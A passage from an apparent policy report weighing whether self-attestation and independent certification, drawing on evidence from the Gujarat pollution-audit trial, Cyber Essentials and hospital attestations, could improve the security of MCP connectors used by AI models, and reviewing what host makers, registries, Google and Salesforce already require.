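These privacy policies are free text, so a developer can leave things out without saying anything untrue, whereas SWIFT requires a bank to answer yes or no for each control. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a platform requires a document that nobody reads than of how often developers would answer a direct question falsely. It also predates MCP, and the platform and its developers have probably changed since.

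### A trial that changed the auditors' incentives

The best evidence on how to make attestations more accurate comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

This system already had safeguards much like those in security certification. The regulator re-certified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

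Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old system, and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one for two years:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could not withhold payment over a bad report.
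3. Staff from engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect these checks. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements from the same place soon afterwards.

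| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% of readings | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% of readings | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, when the true share was 59%. They reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

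Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where they had been assigned at random and faced rechecks. So more honest auditors signing up for the new system doesn't explain the result.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had cut it most. Duflo and colleagues think that plants acted because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. They had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

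The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the readings. Auditors assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the work.

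Under both the old and new systems, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year. Auditors in the new system also still filed some false reports, placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit when only 14% belonged there.

### What a connector scheme could borrow

Security certification is set up largely like the auditing system that failed in Gujarat. SWIFT's users normally pick their own assessors, who may be their own employees, and software companies hire the firms that write their SOC 2 reports. SWIFT's random external assessments resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, but the other parts of the Gujarat reform are missing.

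IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. The allegations are unproven, so they don't show how often certificates are false. But a customer who holds only the certificate could not easily check such an accusation, and IANS warns that companies relying on a flawed certificate may bear the legal risk themselves.

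A directory keeper could copy the Gujarat system quite closely. Publishers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the keeper would assign an assessor at random, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. For the online shop's inbox connector, the second team might send a token issued for another service, which the connector should refuse, and compare the connector's response with the assessor's report. If the second team's results often differed from the assessor's, the assessor would earn less or lose the work.

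The repeat tests would have to follow quickly. A factory's chimney changes little in ten days, but a publisher with weekly releases may have replaced the code by then. A different result would then no longer prove that the first report was wrong. Recording the exact version tested would avoid this problem for software that the second team can still run. For connectors on the publisher's own servers, the team would need to repeat the test within days.

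Rechecking a fifth of connectors is practical for a small directory. Claude's has about 950, so a fifth is 190. If each recheck took two working days, they would occupy about two people full time, in addition to the first assessments. A fifth of the roughly 78,000 listings in the MCP Registry would be 15,600 rechecks, mostly of connectors that hardly anyone uses. Requiring assigned assessors only for connectors with many users or access to sensitive data would make more sense.

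Deploying organisations are harder to reach. Nobody keeps a directory of those that have linked an assistant to their customer records, so nobody could draw a random sample. Host makers come closest to having such a directory, because they can see which organisations have switched on which connectors. A host maker could run a harmless test inside each organisation's setup, such as a query for another customer's record that the gateway should refuse, and compare the result with what the organisation had declared.

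The first claim in premise 3 is weak. Researchers who compared statements with facts found that false or incomplete statements were common, although nobody has measured this for a short list of yes-or-no questions about connectors. The second claim, that checking makes statements true, holds only for some kinds of checking. The card scanners and Gujarat's old auditors were formally independent, but both approved much that should have failed.

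### What self-attestation can still do

Defenders of self-attestation can point out that it is cheap enough to cover every developer. Someone who maintains a free connector in their spare time will not pay for an assessor, and might withdraw the connector if a directory required an assessment. BBBOnLine's strict seal reached only a few hundred websites before it closed. A scheme that covers only a few hundred connectors, however well, gives users no information about the rest.

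Self-attestation can also prompt an organisation to review its own systems. A bank has to check whether every operator uses a second factor before it can honestly say so. Such reviews may partly explain why declared compliance at SWIFT rose sharply in 2018, before independent checks became mandatory.

This benefit disappears when developers can complete the form without doing the check. Developers of GPT Actions had to supply a privacy policy, and many linked to somebody else's. A form works better if it requires evidence of the check. The inbox connector's publisher, for example, might have to enter the date of its last test with a foreign token and upload the connector's response, instead of ticking "we validate tokens". A dishonest publisher could forge this evidence, but a careless one would have to run the test and might discover that the connector fails it.

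The third argument is that a signed statement creates liability. Under CMMC, contractors must confirm every year that they still comply, and failing to comply can expose them to claims under the US False Claims Act, according to Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?*. This gives managers a reason to ask questions before they sign. But the liability depends on who the customer is. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for an untruthful answer on the card industry's questionnaire, and a hobbyist who publishes a connector under a pseudonym faces even less legal risk.

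Self-attestation is therefore reasonable for the many connectors that few people use, as long as users can see that nobody has checked the attestation. SWIFT's label for certified assessors is one model for this. A host could also limit what self-attested connectors can do, for example by letting a connector read public web pages but requiring an independent assessment before it can open the shop's inbox.

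## Do attestation requirements reduce breaches?

Premise 4 of the argument for copying SWIFT's scheme is that requiring attestations reduces breaches. Even if every attestation were true, the premise could be false, because the controls might not stop attacks or the requirement might not lead anyone to adopt controls they would otherwise lack. SWIFT's fraud record can't show whether its requirement reduced breaches, because several other defences were introduced in the same years.

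Much of the relevant research concerns Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It resembles SWIFT's scheme in having a short list of controls and a yearly declaration, but it is open to organisations of every kind and size. The list came from an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, writes that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Anne W heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme. The five controls are:

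- firewalls between the organisation's network and the internet;
- secure configuration, such as replacing default passwords;
- limits on what each user can access, with a second factor at log-in;
- protection against malware;
- prompt security updates.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, its board approves the answers and an assessor reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

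### What the controls can stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, checked the five controls against known software flaws. They drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years, and examined the systems of four small firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would protect each firm from the flaws that applied to it.

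Of the 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm, the controls fully mitigated 95 (69%), partly mitigated 40 and failed to mitigate two. The results were similar for all four firms. But the study involved no attacks on the firms, and the researchers assumed that the firms would apply the controls almost perfectly. They also considered only flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely with widely available tools, which excludes phishing, dishonest employees and attacks tailored to one victim.

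Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues studied real attacks in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024). A company that manages other firms' security gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of them detailed enough to use. They drew each attack as a tree of events, from the first intrusion to the final damage, and marked every point where a control could have interrupted it. In one ransomware case, the intruder probably got in through a phishing email or an unpatched flaw, then created new accounts, moved between machines and encrypted the victim's servers.

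At the earliest point in the attack, the five controls alone would have been enough in 25 of the 45 cases. Another 19 cases also required a measure outside the scheme, and the remaining case required only an outside measure. Across the whole first phase of each attack, the controls alone would have been enough in only 17 cases. The most useful additions were logging and monitoring, which could have helped in 26 cases, and staff training, which could have helped in 23.

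This is better evidence than a list of software flaws because attackers had actually used these methods. But the researchers judged with hindsight where a control would have worked, and they had no comparable set of failed attacks. Their results therefore show how the controls could have helped these victims, but they don't measure how much less often organisations with the controls suffer a breach.

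Between them, these studies make a reasonable case that a few basic controls obstruct many ordinary break-ins. They say nothing about prompt injection.

### The official evaluation of Cyber Essentials

The government commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) to study the scheme's effects. Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had, and interviewed 33 of the first group. It considered comparing the same organisations before and after certification, but that would have taken longer.

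Most users were positive, and 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But the evaluators did not measure attacks, partly because attacks can be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. They compared users with organisations that had never had a certificate, but adjusted only for size and nation, not for other differences that might affect security. The two groups gave very similar answers to some questions. For example, 96% of users and 94% of the other group agreed that their whole organisation took cyber security seriously.

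Users also rated, out of 10, how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification. The average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Taken literally, this means that the scheme changed very little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that users overestimated what they would have done, since some said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they didn't know about. That is plausible, but if so, users may also have overestimated what certification achieved.

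The evaluation also cites an NCSC figure, based on claims data from 2022, that organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. By the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024, the figure had risen to 92%. Anne W says this figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, cited it in a speech published by the UK government, saying of the scheme's benefits that "we can now prove that it does".

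A strength of the comparison is that it uses claims instead of opinions and holds the insurance policy constant. However, the figure was published without the number of claims, and there is no sign that it was adjusted for the firms' size, industry or earlier security. Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. The free policy covers losses up to £25,000 and is available only to organisations with yearly turnover below £20 million. Some of those interviewed for the evaluation already had better cover elsewhere. After a breach, such a firm might claim on its main policy and never appear in the data. A firm that had deliberately bought the other policy in the comparison would be more likely to use it.

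The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* was sceptical of the scheme at its anniversary, noting that attacks were at record highs and that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. With so few organisations certified, the record number of attacks is poor evidence against the scheme. Even if certificates prevented every breach at those organisations, the national total would hardly change.

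### How certified firms can look safer for no reason

The insurance figure would be misleading if firms that were already careful were more likely to get a certificate. Suppose 10,000 small firms hold the same policy. Of these, 4,000 are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year, while 6,000 are careless and have a 10% chance. Suppose also that certification has no effect on anyone's security. It takes some work, so most of the 2,000 firms that get a certificate are careful ones:

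| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims in a year | Claims per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 1,900 | 100 | 19 + 10 = 29 | 1.5 |
| Without a certificate | 2,100 | 5,900 | 21 + 590 = 611 | 7.6 |

Certified firms make 81% fewer claims per firm than uncertified ones, although the certificate has prevented none. The total is 640 claims, the same as it would have been without the scheme, and it would still be 640 if the government required all 10,000 firms to get the certificate. If half the certified firms that suffer a loss claim on a different policy instead, the difference per firm grows to more than 90%.

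The example doesn't rule out an effect from Cyber Essentials. Selection alone could produce a gap this large only if careful and careless firms differed greatly and careful firms were much more likely to get certified. The gap could easily come from both selection and the certificate, but the published percentage doesn't show how much of it the certificate caused.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Edelman found that untrustworthy websites were over-represented among those with a TRUSTe seal, which was easy to get. Cyber Essentials has stricter requirements, so it is less attractive to a firm that only wants a badge. In addition, 35% of users told the evaluators that they first got a certificate mainly because a contract required it. Careful firms may be less over-represented in that group, but firms that win government contracts probably differ from other firms in many ways.

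Breaches can also lead organisations to adopt controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium-sized and large businesses and wealthier charities more than once. Among those that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview, the rate of gaining all five Cyber Essentials controls by the second was 2.5 times the rate of losing them. Among those with no incident, it was 1.1 times. Of the organisations with a harmful incident, 57% had another, while 16% of those that had reported none went on to have one. Simply comparing breach rates between organisations with and without the controls could therefore make the controls look useless or even harmful, because frequent victims tend to be the ones adopting them.

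The survey relies on what organisations say about themselves, but it shows why researchers need to follow the same organisations over time.

### A requirement at St James's Place

One way to reduce selection bias is to look at firms that had to get a certificate. St James's Place, a British wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of small financial advice businesses and reports around 80% fewer security incidents. IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, quotes this figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*.

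The whole network had to take part, so the result can't be explained by careful businesses choosing to join. That makes the result more relevant to premise 4 than the insurance data. But there is no comparison group to show how many incidents similar businesses had over the same period. The company may have introduced other protections at the same time or changed what it counted as an incident, and it has a reason to present its own decision as a success.

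Clark made the broader claim in the anniversary speech that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The evaluation published the same day offers little support for this. Of 315 users that answered a question about using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risks, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

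### Hospitals that attested to "meaningful use"

The strongest study of attestation and breaches is about American hospitals. To encourage the use of electronic health records, the US government ran an incentive programme that required hospitals to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of them, which included having assessed the security risks. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) examined whether hospitals that attested to the first stage of the programme later had fewer data breaches.

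They combined two methods to deal with selection. The first was to estimate how likely each hospital was to attest, given its recorded characteristics, and compare hospitals with a similar likelihood. The second was to compare changes over time instead of levels. If breaches fell from 10 to 6 per 100 hospitals among those that attested, and from 10 to 8 among similar hospitals that did not, the estimated effect would be two fewer breaches per 100, not four. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

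The effect depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | In the short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as an attack by outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement the following year |
| Accidental, by the hospital's own people | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by the hospital's own people | No link with attestation | No link with attestation |

The early fall in external breaches is consistent with hospitals closing obvious gaps to meet the standard and then stopping. Accidents may have risen early on because staff were still learning to use new systems, or because better monitoring uncovered accidents that hospitals would previously have missed. The lack of a link with malicious breaches by insiders is unsurprising, because dishonest employees often have permission to see the records they steal.

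These explanations are plausible but not established. Matching also accounts only for recorded characteristics. For example, a hospital with an unusually capable head of security might both attest early and suffer fewer attacks, and the reason might not appear in the data.

The main difficulty is that hospitals were adopting electronic records at the same time as they began attesting, which also changes how data can leak. Kim and Kwon (2019) studied how adopting the records and working towards meaningful use affected breaches, apart from the attestation itself. Some attestations may also have been untrue. *Kansas hospital pays $250K to settle charges it falsified EHR security risk* (Dissent, 2019) reports a settlement by a 25-bed hospital accused of attesting to a security assessment it had not done. If there were many such cases, the study would underestimate what honest attestation can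 achieve.

For connectors, the effect of attestation on each kind of breach matters more than its overall effect. An attestation scheme might reduce break-ins at publishers without reducing data theft by the publishers themselves, just as the hospitals' attestations had no measurable effect on breaches by malicious insiders. Prompt injection fits none of the hospital categories well, because an outsider gets an authorised agent to send the data.

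### Payment cards and ISO 27001

Compliance figures from the payment-card industry are hard to connect to breaches because violations are also common among shops in general. Rahaman and colleagues found that 86% of the online shops they scanned had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. If investigators found that 90% of the shops that lost card data had been breaking the industry's security standard, that rate would be only slightly higher than the rate among shops in general. Investigators also search a breached shop much more thoroughly than a scanner searches any other shop, so they would find more violations even if the victims were no worse.

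A useful study would have to assess all shops in the same way, before anyone knew which ones would lose data. It would also have to distinguish following the standard from holding a certificate, because a certified shop can still break the rules. An investigation would count that shop as non-compliant, while a customer would see it as certified.

ISO 27001, the international standard to which Salesloft is certified, raises a similar problem. It certifies that an organisation has a system for managing security, and the organisation largely decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The Cyber Essentials evaluation included 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but had never had Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but respondents usually have little reason to exaggerate their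 failings. A counterparty that relies on a well-known certificate may therefore be trusting a firm that lacks basic protection.

The theft from Drift happened even though Salesloft had yearly outside audits, but one breach at an audited company is not enough to judge whether audits reduce breaches. Researchers would need to know how often similar companies without such audits lose data.

### Paperwork, or a budget and a deadline

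Critics of attestation argue that it can make security worse. Collecting evidence for an assessor takes time that a security team could spend fixing flaws. Managers may also relax once they have the certificate, and may spend money on the controls in the questionnaire even when those controls don't address the organisation's main risk.

Some Cyber Essentials users told the evaluators something similar. One view was that the scheme was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. Several organisations found annual recertification increasingly hard. Some customers still sent the same long questionnaires despite the certificate, and one medium-sized company said that being certified "just increases the scope" of a customer's security check.

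Others found that the requirement helped them get things done. A large company discovered 500 to 600 machines close to the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. At a medium-sized charity, the staff responsible for security could now point to the scheme's criteria, where before they had needed permission or extra meetings to act. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts in England, began installing security updates within 14 days. It also saved up to four hours on each customer questionnaire it no longer had to fill in.

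The longitudinal survey strengthens this defence. If organisations often improve their security only after a harmful incident, a yearly deadline could prompt the same work before anyone has lost data. Security staff whose budget requests have been refused can tell their managers that the company will lose a contract without the money. In the evaluation, 76% of Cyber Essentials users said they had taken steps beyond the five controls, though some would probably have done so anyway.

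Both sides can find support in the hospital study. External breaches fell early and then did not fall further, as they would if hospitals did overdue work to meet the deadline and then stopped. Accidents rose early, which could have happened because hospitals neglected their staff's habits while preparing to attest, although other explanations are possible.

Whether an attestation requirement reduces breaches probably depends on how much of the effort goes into the security controls themselves. Suppose a two-person connector publisher can spare 60 hours a year for security. If attestation means running seven tests and uploading the results, it might take 10 hours, most of which the publisher should have spent on those tests anyway. If it requires 40 hours of writing policies for an assessor, only 20 remain for fixing flaws. Large companies can hire someone to write the policies, so the same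 requirement is a much greater burden for a small publisher.

### How strong the evidence is, and what applies to small publishers

For the claim that a requirement to attest causes fewer breaches, the evidence ranks as follows, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Johnson | Similar hospitals that did not attest, before and after | Mixed: fewer external breaches at first | Attestation coincided with new record systems |
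| St James's Place | The same network before the requirement | About 80% fewer incidents | No comparison group |
| Insurance claims | Firms with the same policy but no certificate | 80% to 92% fewer claims | Selection, and claims made elsewhere |
| Pye Tait Consulting | Organisations that never had a certificate | Users believe they are safer | Attacks not measured |

Studies that report larger effects tend to rely on weaker comparisons. The hospital study deals best with selection bias, and its results are the least favorable to attestation. A cautious reading is that requiring attestation can prevent some break-ins, perhaps mainly in the first year, but that reductions of 80% or more are unlikely to be due to the requirement alone.

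Evidence that the controls themselves work is stronger, and some of it applies to small software publishers. The four firms that Such and colleagues examined included a web developer, whose computers and servers may well resemble a connector publisher's. But for 38 of the 40 flaws that the controls only partly mitigated, the firm had to wait for someone else to release a fix. A connector publisher is often the one that has to release the fix. Cyber Essentials would require it to install other companies' updates promptly, but its users also need it to find and repair the flaws in its own connector.

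The arrangement at St James's Place is the closest to what a directory keeper might do, since one large company set a condition for many small businesses that depended on it. But the incidents were probably quite different, because financial advisers mainly need to protect their office computers and email accounts, while a publisher also has to protect its release process and its customers' tokens. The advisers also had to pass the independently tested version of the scheme, so their experience provides little evidence about self-attestation.

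The hospital results are harder to apply to someone who maintains a connector alone. Hospitals have administrators, legal departments and a financial reason to attest, and a volunteer may have none of these.

A directory keeper could produce better evidence by introducing a requirement gradually. As in the Gujarat trial, it could assign groups by lottery, with one group of publishers required to attest in the first year and the other in the second. A difference between the groups in the first year could not then be explained by which publishers chose to attest. But breaches are rare. If 2% of connectors had a breach each year and the requirement halved that rate, the keeper would need about 2,300 connectors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Claude's directory had about 950 in total.

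A smaller directory could instead measure outcomes it can observe more often than breaches, such as how quickly publishers fix reported flaws or whether their connectors reject tokens issued for another service. These measurements would show whether the requirement changed what publishers do. To estimate the effect on breaches, researchers would still have to combine results from several directories or follow publishers for years.

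## Who could require attestation, and how could they enforce it?

Premise 5 of the argument for copying SWIFT's scheme is that somebody can make attestation a condition of connecting. Nobody can require attestation of every connector, but several companies can require it of some. The services that hold the data, such as Google for Gmail or Salesforce for customer records, are best placed to do this because any connector needs their permission to read that data.

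All SWIFT users have a contract with one cooperative, SWIFT itself. According to the National Bank of Belgium, the G10 central banks oversee SWIFT, and a wider forum that includes central banks from the G20 discusses its Customer Security Programme.

MCP has no such centre. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's report on a conference, MCP core maintainer Paul Carleton said that developers traditionally register an application with a service before connecting to it, whereas MCP has to link hosts and connectors that have no prior relationship. A programmer can also write a connector and run it on their own computer without listing it in any directory.

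### What host makers demand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each decide which connectors appear in their own catalogues.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Paying Claude customers | People and businesses whose identity OpenAI has verified | Verified businesses that own or control the connector's server |
| Check before listing | Automatic scan; for the "Verified" label, a test of each tool | Automatic scans or manual review, with a demonstration account | Automatic checks, then a manual test of each tool, including hostile scenarios |
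| Check after listing | May review or test again | Compares tool definitions with the published ones periodically | Monitors for faults and violations; publishers resubmit significant changes |
| Strongest sanction in the rules | Removal for any reason | Removal for any reason, without notice | "Corrective action" |

Publishers in Claude's directory already make a kind of self-attestation. Under Anthropic's terms, they warrant that their software follows the directory policy, and they agree to maintain its security and investigate reports of flaws. The policy forbids software that transfers money or hides instructions in tool descriptions. It also requires developers to verify that they control the web domains their connectors use, but the directory doesn't require technical proof of that control.

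A new connector normally enters the directory with a "Community" label after an automatic scan. Anthropic may later choose it for the closer review that leads to a "Verified" label, but warns that this "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change the tools afterwards.

OpenAI checks some of those changes before they reach users. Suppose the publisher of the online shop's inbox connector adds a tool called `delete_ticket` and rewrites the description of `read_ticket`. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, users don't get `delete_ticket` until it passes automatic checks, and they keep the old description of `read_ticket` until the new description passes. This helps against a publisher that slips hostile instructions into a description. But the calls still go to the publisher's live server, and changes there take effect before any scan can find them.

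OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also ban connectors that mainly give unofficial access to someone else's service. Reviewers who enforce this rule would keep out an impostor like postmark-mcp.

Microsoft does the most extensive testing. It tries each tool with normal, unusual and adversarial requests, and requires publishers to limit the tool's access to what it needs. Its review therefore covers some of the behaviour that matters for prompt injection.

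Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mostly cover what a connector does and which data it collects. They include little about how a publisher protects its release accounts or stored tokens, and a weakness of that kind was behind the Drift theft. Both companies could easily add these controls to their submission forms, but enforcement would be weak. A user who knows a connector's address can add it to Claude without the directory and give it the same technical access. OpenAI also allows custom connections for private use. A publisher that leaves the directory is therefore harder to find, but users can still connect to it.

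Host makers could close this loophole by refusing unlisted connectors, but companies could not then connect their own internal systems. A more practical rule would let an organisation's administrator approve an unlisted connector after a warning, and stop other employees from adding one.

The published rules don't name any connector that any of the three companies has removed. Publishers have little reason to fear a sanction they have never seen used, so host makers would make their rules more effective by disclosing how many connectors they reject or remove and why.

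### The MCP Registry and the Agentic AI Foundation

The official MCP Registry's maintainers designed it as an open list, so it may not suit a common attestation requirement, even though it seems the natural place for one. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) described its contents as publishers' "self-reported information", which other directories would select from and present to users. The registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the connector's name, but leaves security scanning to package registries and other directories. Model Context Protocol does not intend hosts to read from the registry directly.

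Under the moderation policy for Model Context Protocol's connector directory, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and connectors that don't work, but they don't remove a connector for having security vulnerabilities. They usually mark a removed connector as deleted but leave its entry readable, and they rely on other directories to drop it too.

The registry could still carry attestations without enforcing them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a publisher can add up to four kilobytes of its own information to an entry, and nobody can alter the entry for a version once it is published. Four kilobytes is enough for a link to an attestation, its date and the assessor's name. Directories that copy the registry could then show the attestation or refuse connectors that lack one.

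The Agentic AI Foundation is neutral and has members, but it has no contract with most connector publishers. Its *Introducing the MCPA* announces a certification that tests people's knowledge of MCP, not the security of connectors. Carleton mentioned work on conformance tests and on using registries to establish trust. The foundation could reserve an official mark for connectors that pass such tests, but publishers who don't want the mark could ignore the tests.

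The App Defense Alliance, a sister organisation within the Linux Foundation, has more experience with security certification. It is backed by Google, Meta and Microsoft, writes security standards for applications and authorises laboratories to test against them. In May 2026 it published its first list of certified mobile apps, with 45 entries, and was developing an assessment for AI applications, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). Hosts could adopt that assessment when it is ready instead of each creating their own. But 45 apps is a very small number, and hosts would find it hard to require a standard that only its keenest supporters meet.

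### Customers and insurers

Large customers can control even connectors that are not in any directory. Dartmouth, an American university, reviews every Claude connector for security risk before its members may use it, and repeats the review only if the connector's access changes. Host makers provide controls for this. Administrators can see in Microsoft's admin centre whether each MCP server is available or blocked, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes similar central control for its business customers.

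If a thousand organisations each reviewed the same connector, they would duplicate a great deal of work, and its publisher would have to answer a thousand questionnaires. They could avoid most of this by accepting one independent assessment. The shop has no security department and no bargaining power, so it would benefit from whatever larger customers had demanded, but only for connectors those customers also use.

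Insurers can enforce a requirement by refusing to pay claims. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had stated in its application that it required a second factor at log-in but had used one only for its firewall. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

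This is harsher than anything in SWIFT's scheme, and the insurer needs to investigate only those who claim. But it comes after the damage, and the people whose data was stolen gain nothing when their supplier loses its insurance. An insurer could do more good by requiring an outside test before it sells a policy. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, was set up to combine certification and insurance in this way. Neither approach reaches a volunteer publisher with no insurance.

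### Services that hold the data

A connector to Gmail needs a token from Google whether or not it uses MCP, and whether it runs on a server or a laptop. Google can therefore set conditions that publishers can't avoid by leaving a directory, and it began doing so long before MCP existed.

In October 2018, Wen (2018) announced tighter rules for applications that use Google's interfaces, three months after the Wall Street Journal reported how outside developers could read Gmail users' messages. The rules took effect on 15 January 2019, and existing applications had until 15 February to apply for review. Those that missed the deadline would be unable to add users from 22 February, and Google would revoke their access on 31 March. Consumer applications that could read or change messages also had to pass an outside security assessment by the end of 2019.

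The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019) put the cost of the required security assessment at $15,000 to $75,000 or more a year, with only two firms approved to carry it out. James Ivings, whose small company helped people unsubscribe from mailing lists, expected to have to close the business or stop working with Gmail. The rule exempted applications that worked only with companies' accounts, where an administrator decides which applications to allow.

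Google now uses the App Defense Alliance's cloud application assessment. Every application with access to the most sensitive data must pass it each year. Google's *Security Assessment* explains that the depth of checking depends on the number of users, the permissions and other signs of risk. Once an application has had the deeper check, it must keep having it. The price has fallen a long way. When D'Mello (2024, *Casa verification*) asked other developers about the end of Google's free self-scan, one pointed to a negotiated price of $540 a year. In May 2026, Temple (2026, *CASA Assessment*) expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small applications.

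A developer who replied to Temple gave a good argument for such a rule. The developer suggested checking whether the applications needed the restricted permissions, since less sensitive ones that don't trigger the assessment are often enough. Anyone who follows this advice avoids the fee, and a thief who steals the application's tokens gets less data.

Microsoft has separate programmes for self-attestation and independent assessment. In the self-attestation programme, Publisher Attestation, developers of applications and agents answer questions on more than 80 points about security, data and law. Most developers finish within an hour. Microsoft checks for inconsistencies, such as links that don't work, but does not verify the answers. Developers must complete the attestation for every application for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. Microsoft can revoke the status if it finds a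 misleading answer or the application has a security failure.

The optional Microsoft 365 Certification adds an independent audit. Developers have 60 days to provide evidence, and most need a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Excessive permissions, poor patching or administrator log-ins without a second factor cause automatic failure. Microsoft normally samples four systems from a publisher with more than 30, though analysts can take more if those differ. By default, customers' administrators can see the evidence itself, which is more than most SWIFT users show their counterparties.

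**Salesforce's locked controls.** The closest existing scheme to SWIFT's is the one that Salesforce introduced after the Drift theft. It applies to partners whose application connects to more than two customers' live systems. By 11 May 2026, Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required them to adopt and attest to four controls:

- a one-time secret for each log-in, so a thief who intercepts the log-in code can't use it;
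- a new refresh token (the longer-lived credential that obtains access tokens) after each use, with the old one cancelled;
- cancellation of any refresh token that nobody has used for 30 days;
- a list of up to 256 internet addresses from which the application may renew its access.

A partner can attest only to controls it has already switched on. Once the partner confirms them, Salesforce locks the settings, so the partner can't switch off a control later and can change only the list of permitted IP addresses. That list might have hindered the Drift thief, some of whose traffic came through Tor, but an intruder inside a partner's own network could still renew tokens from a permitted address.

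Salesforce may remove partners that don't comply from its marketplace, AgentExchange, or suspend their connections. It has shown that it will cut off well-known companies. On 28 August 2025 it disabled every Salesloft integration, including Drift, according to its *Security Advisories*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce restored the others after Mandiant's investigation but kept Drift disabled. In November it pulled all applications by Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, after unusual activity (Enterprise Security Tech's *Salesforce Yanks Gainsight Apps Amid OAuth Turmoil* (2025)). In June 2026, a month after the attestation deadline, it disabled the connection of the sales tool Klue Battlecards, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

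In all these cases, Salesforce acted after a security problem, which is easier to justify to customers than cutting off a working application over a missing form. Incidents also continued after the deadline, as the Klue case shows, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the four controls failed or the intruder got around them.

Since September 2025, Salesforce has also blocked most users from connecting applications that their organisation hasn't installed (Salesforce's *Get Ready* (2025)). Marketplace applications go through a separate security review, which costs $999 per attempt for paid products, according to the consultancy Tekunda. That review has a familiar gap, because a publisher can list an upgraded version of a reviewed package immediately, without another full review, according to Salesforce's *Periodic Security Re-Reviews on AgentExchange*.

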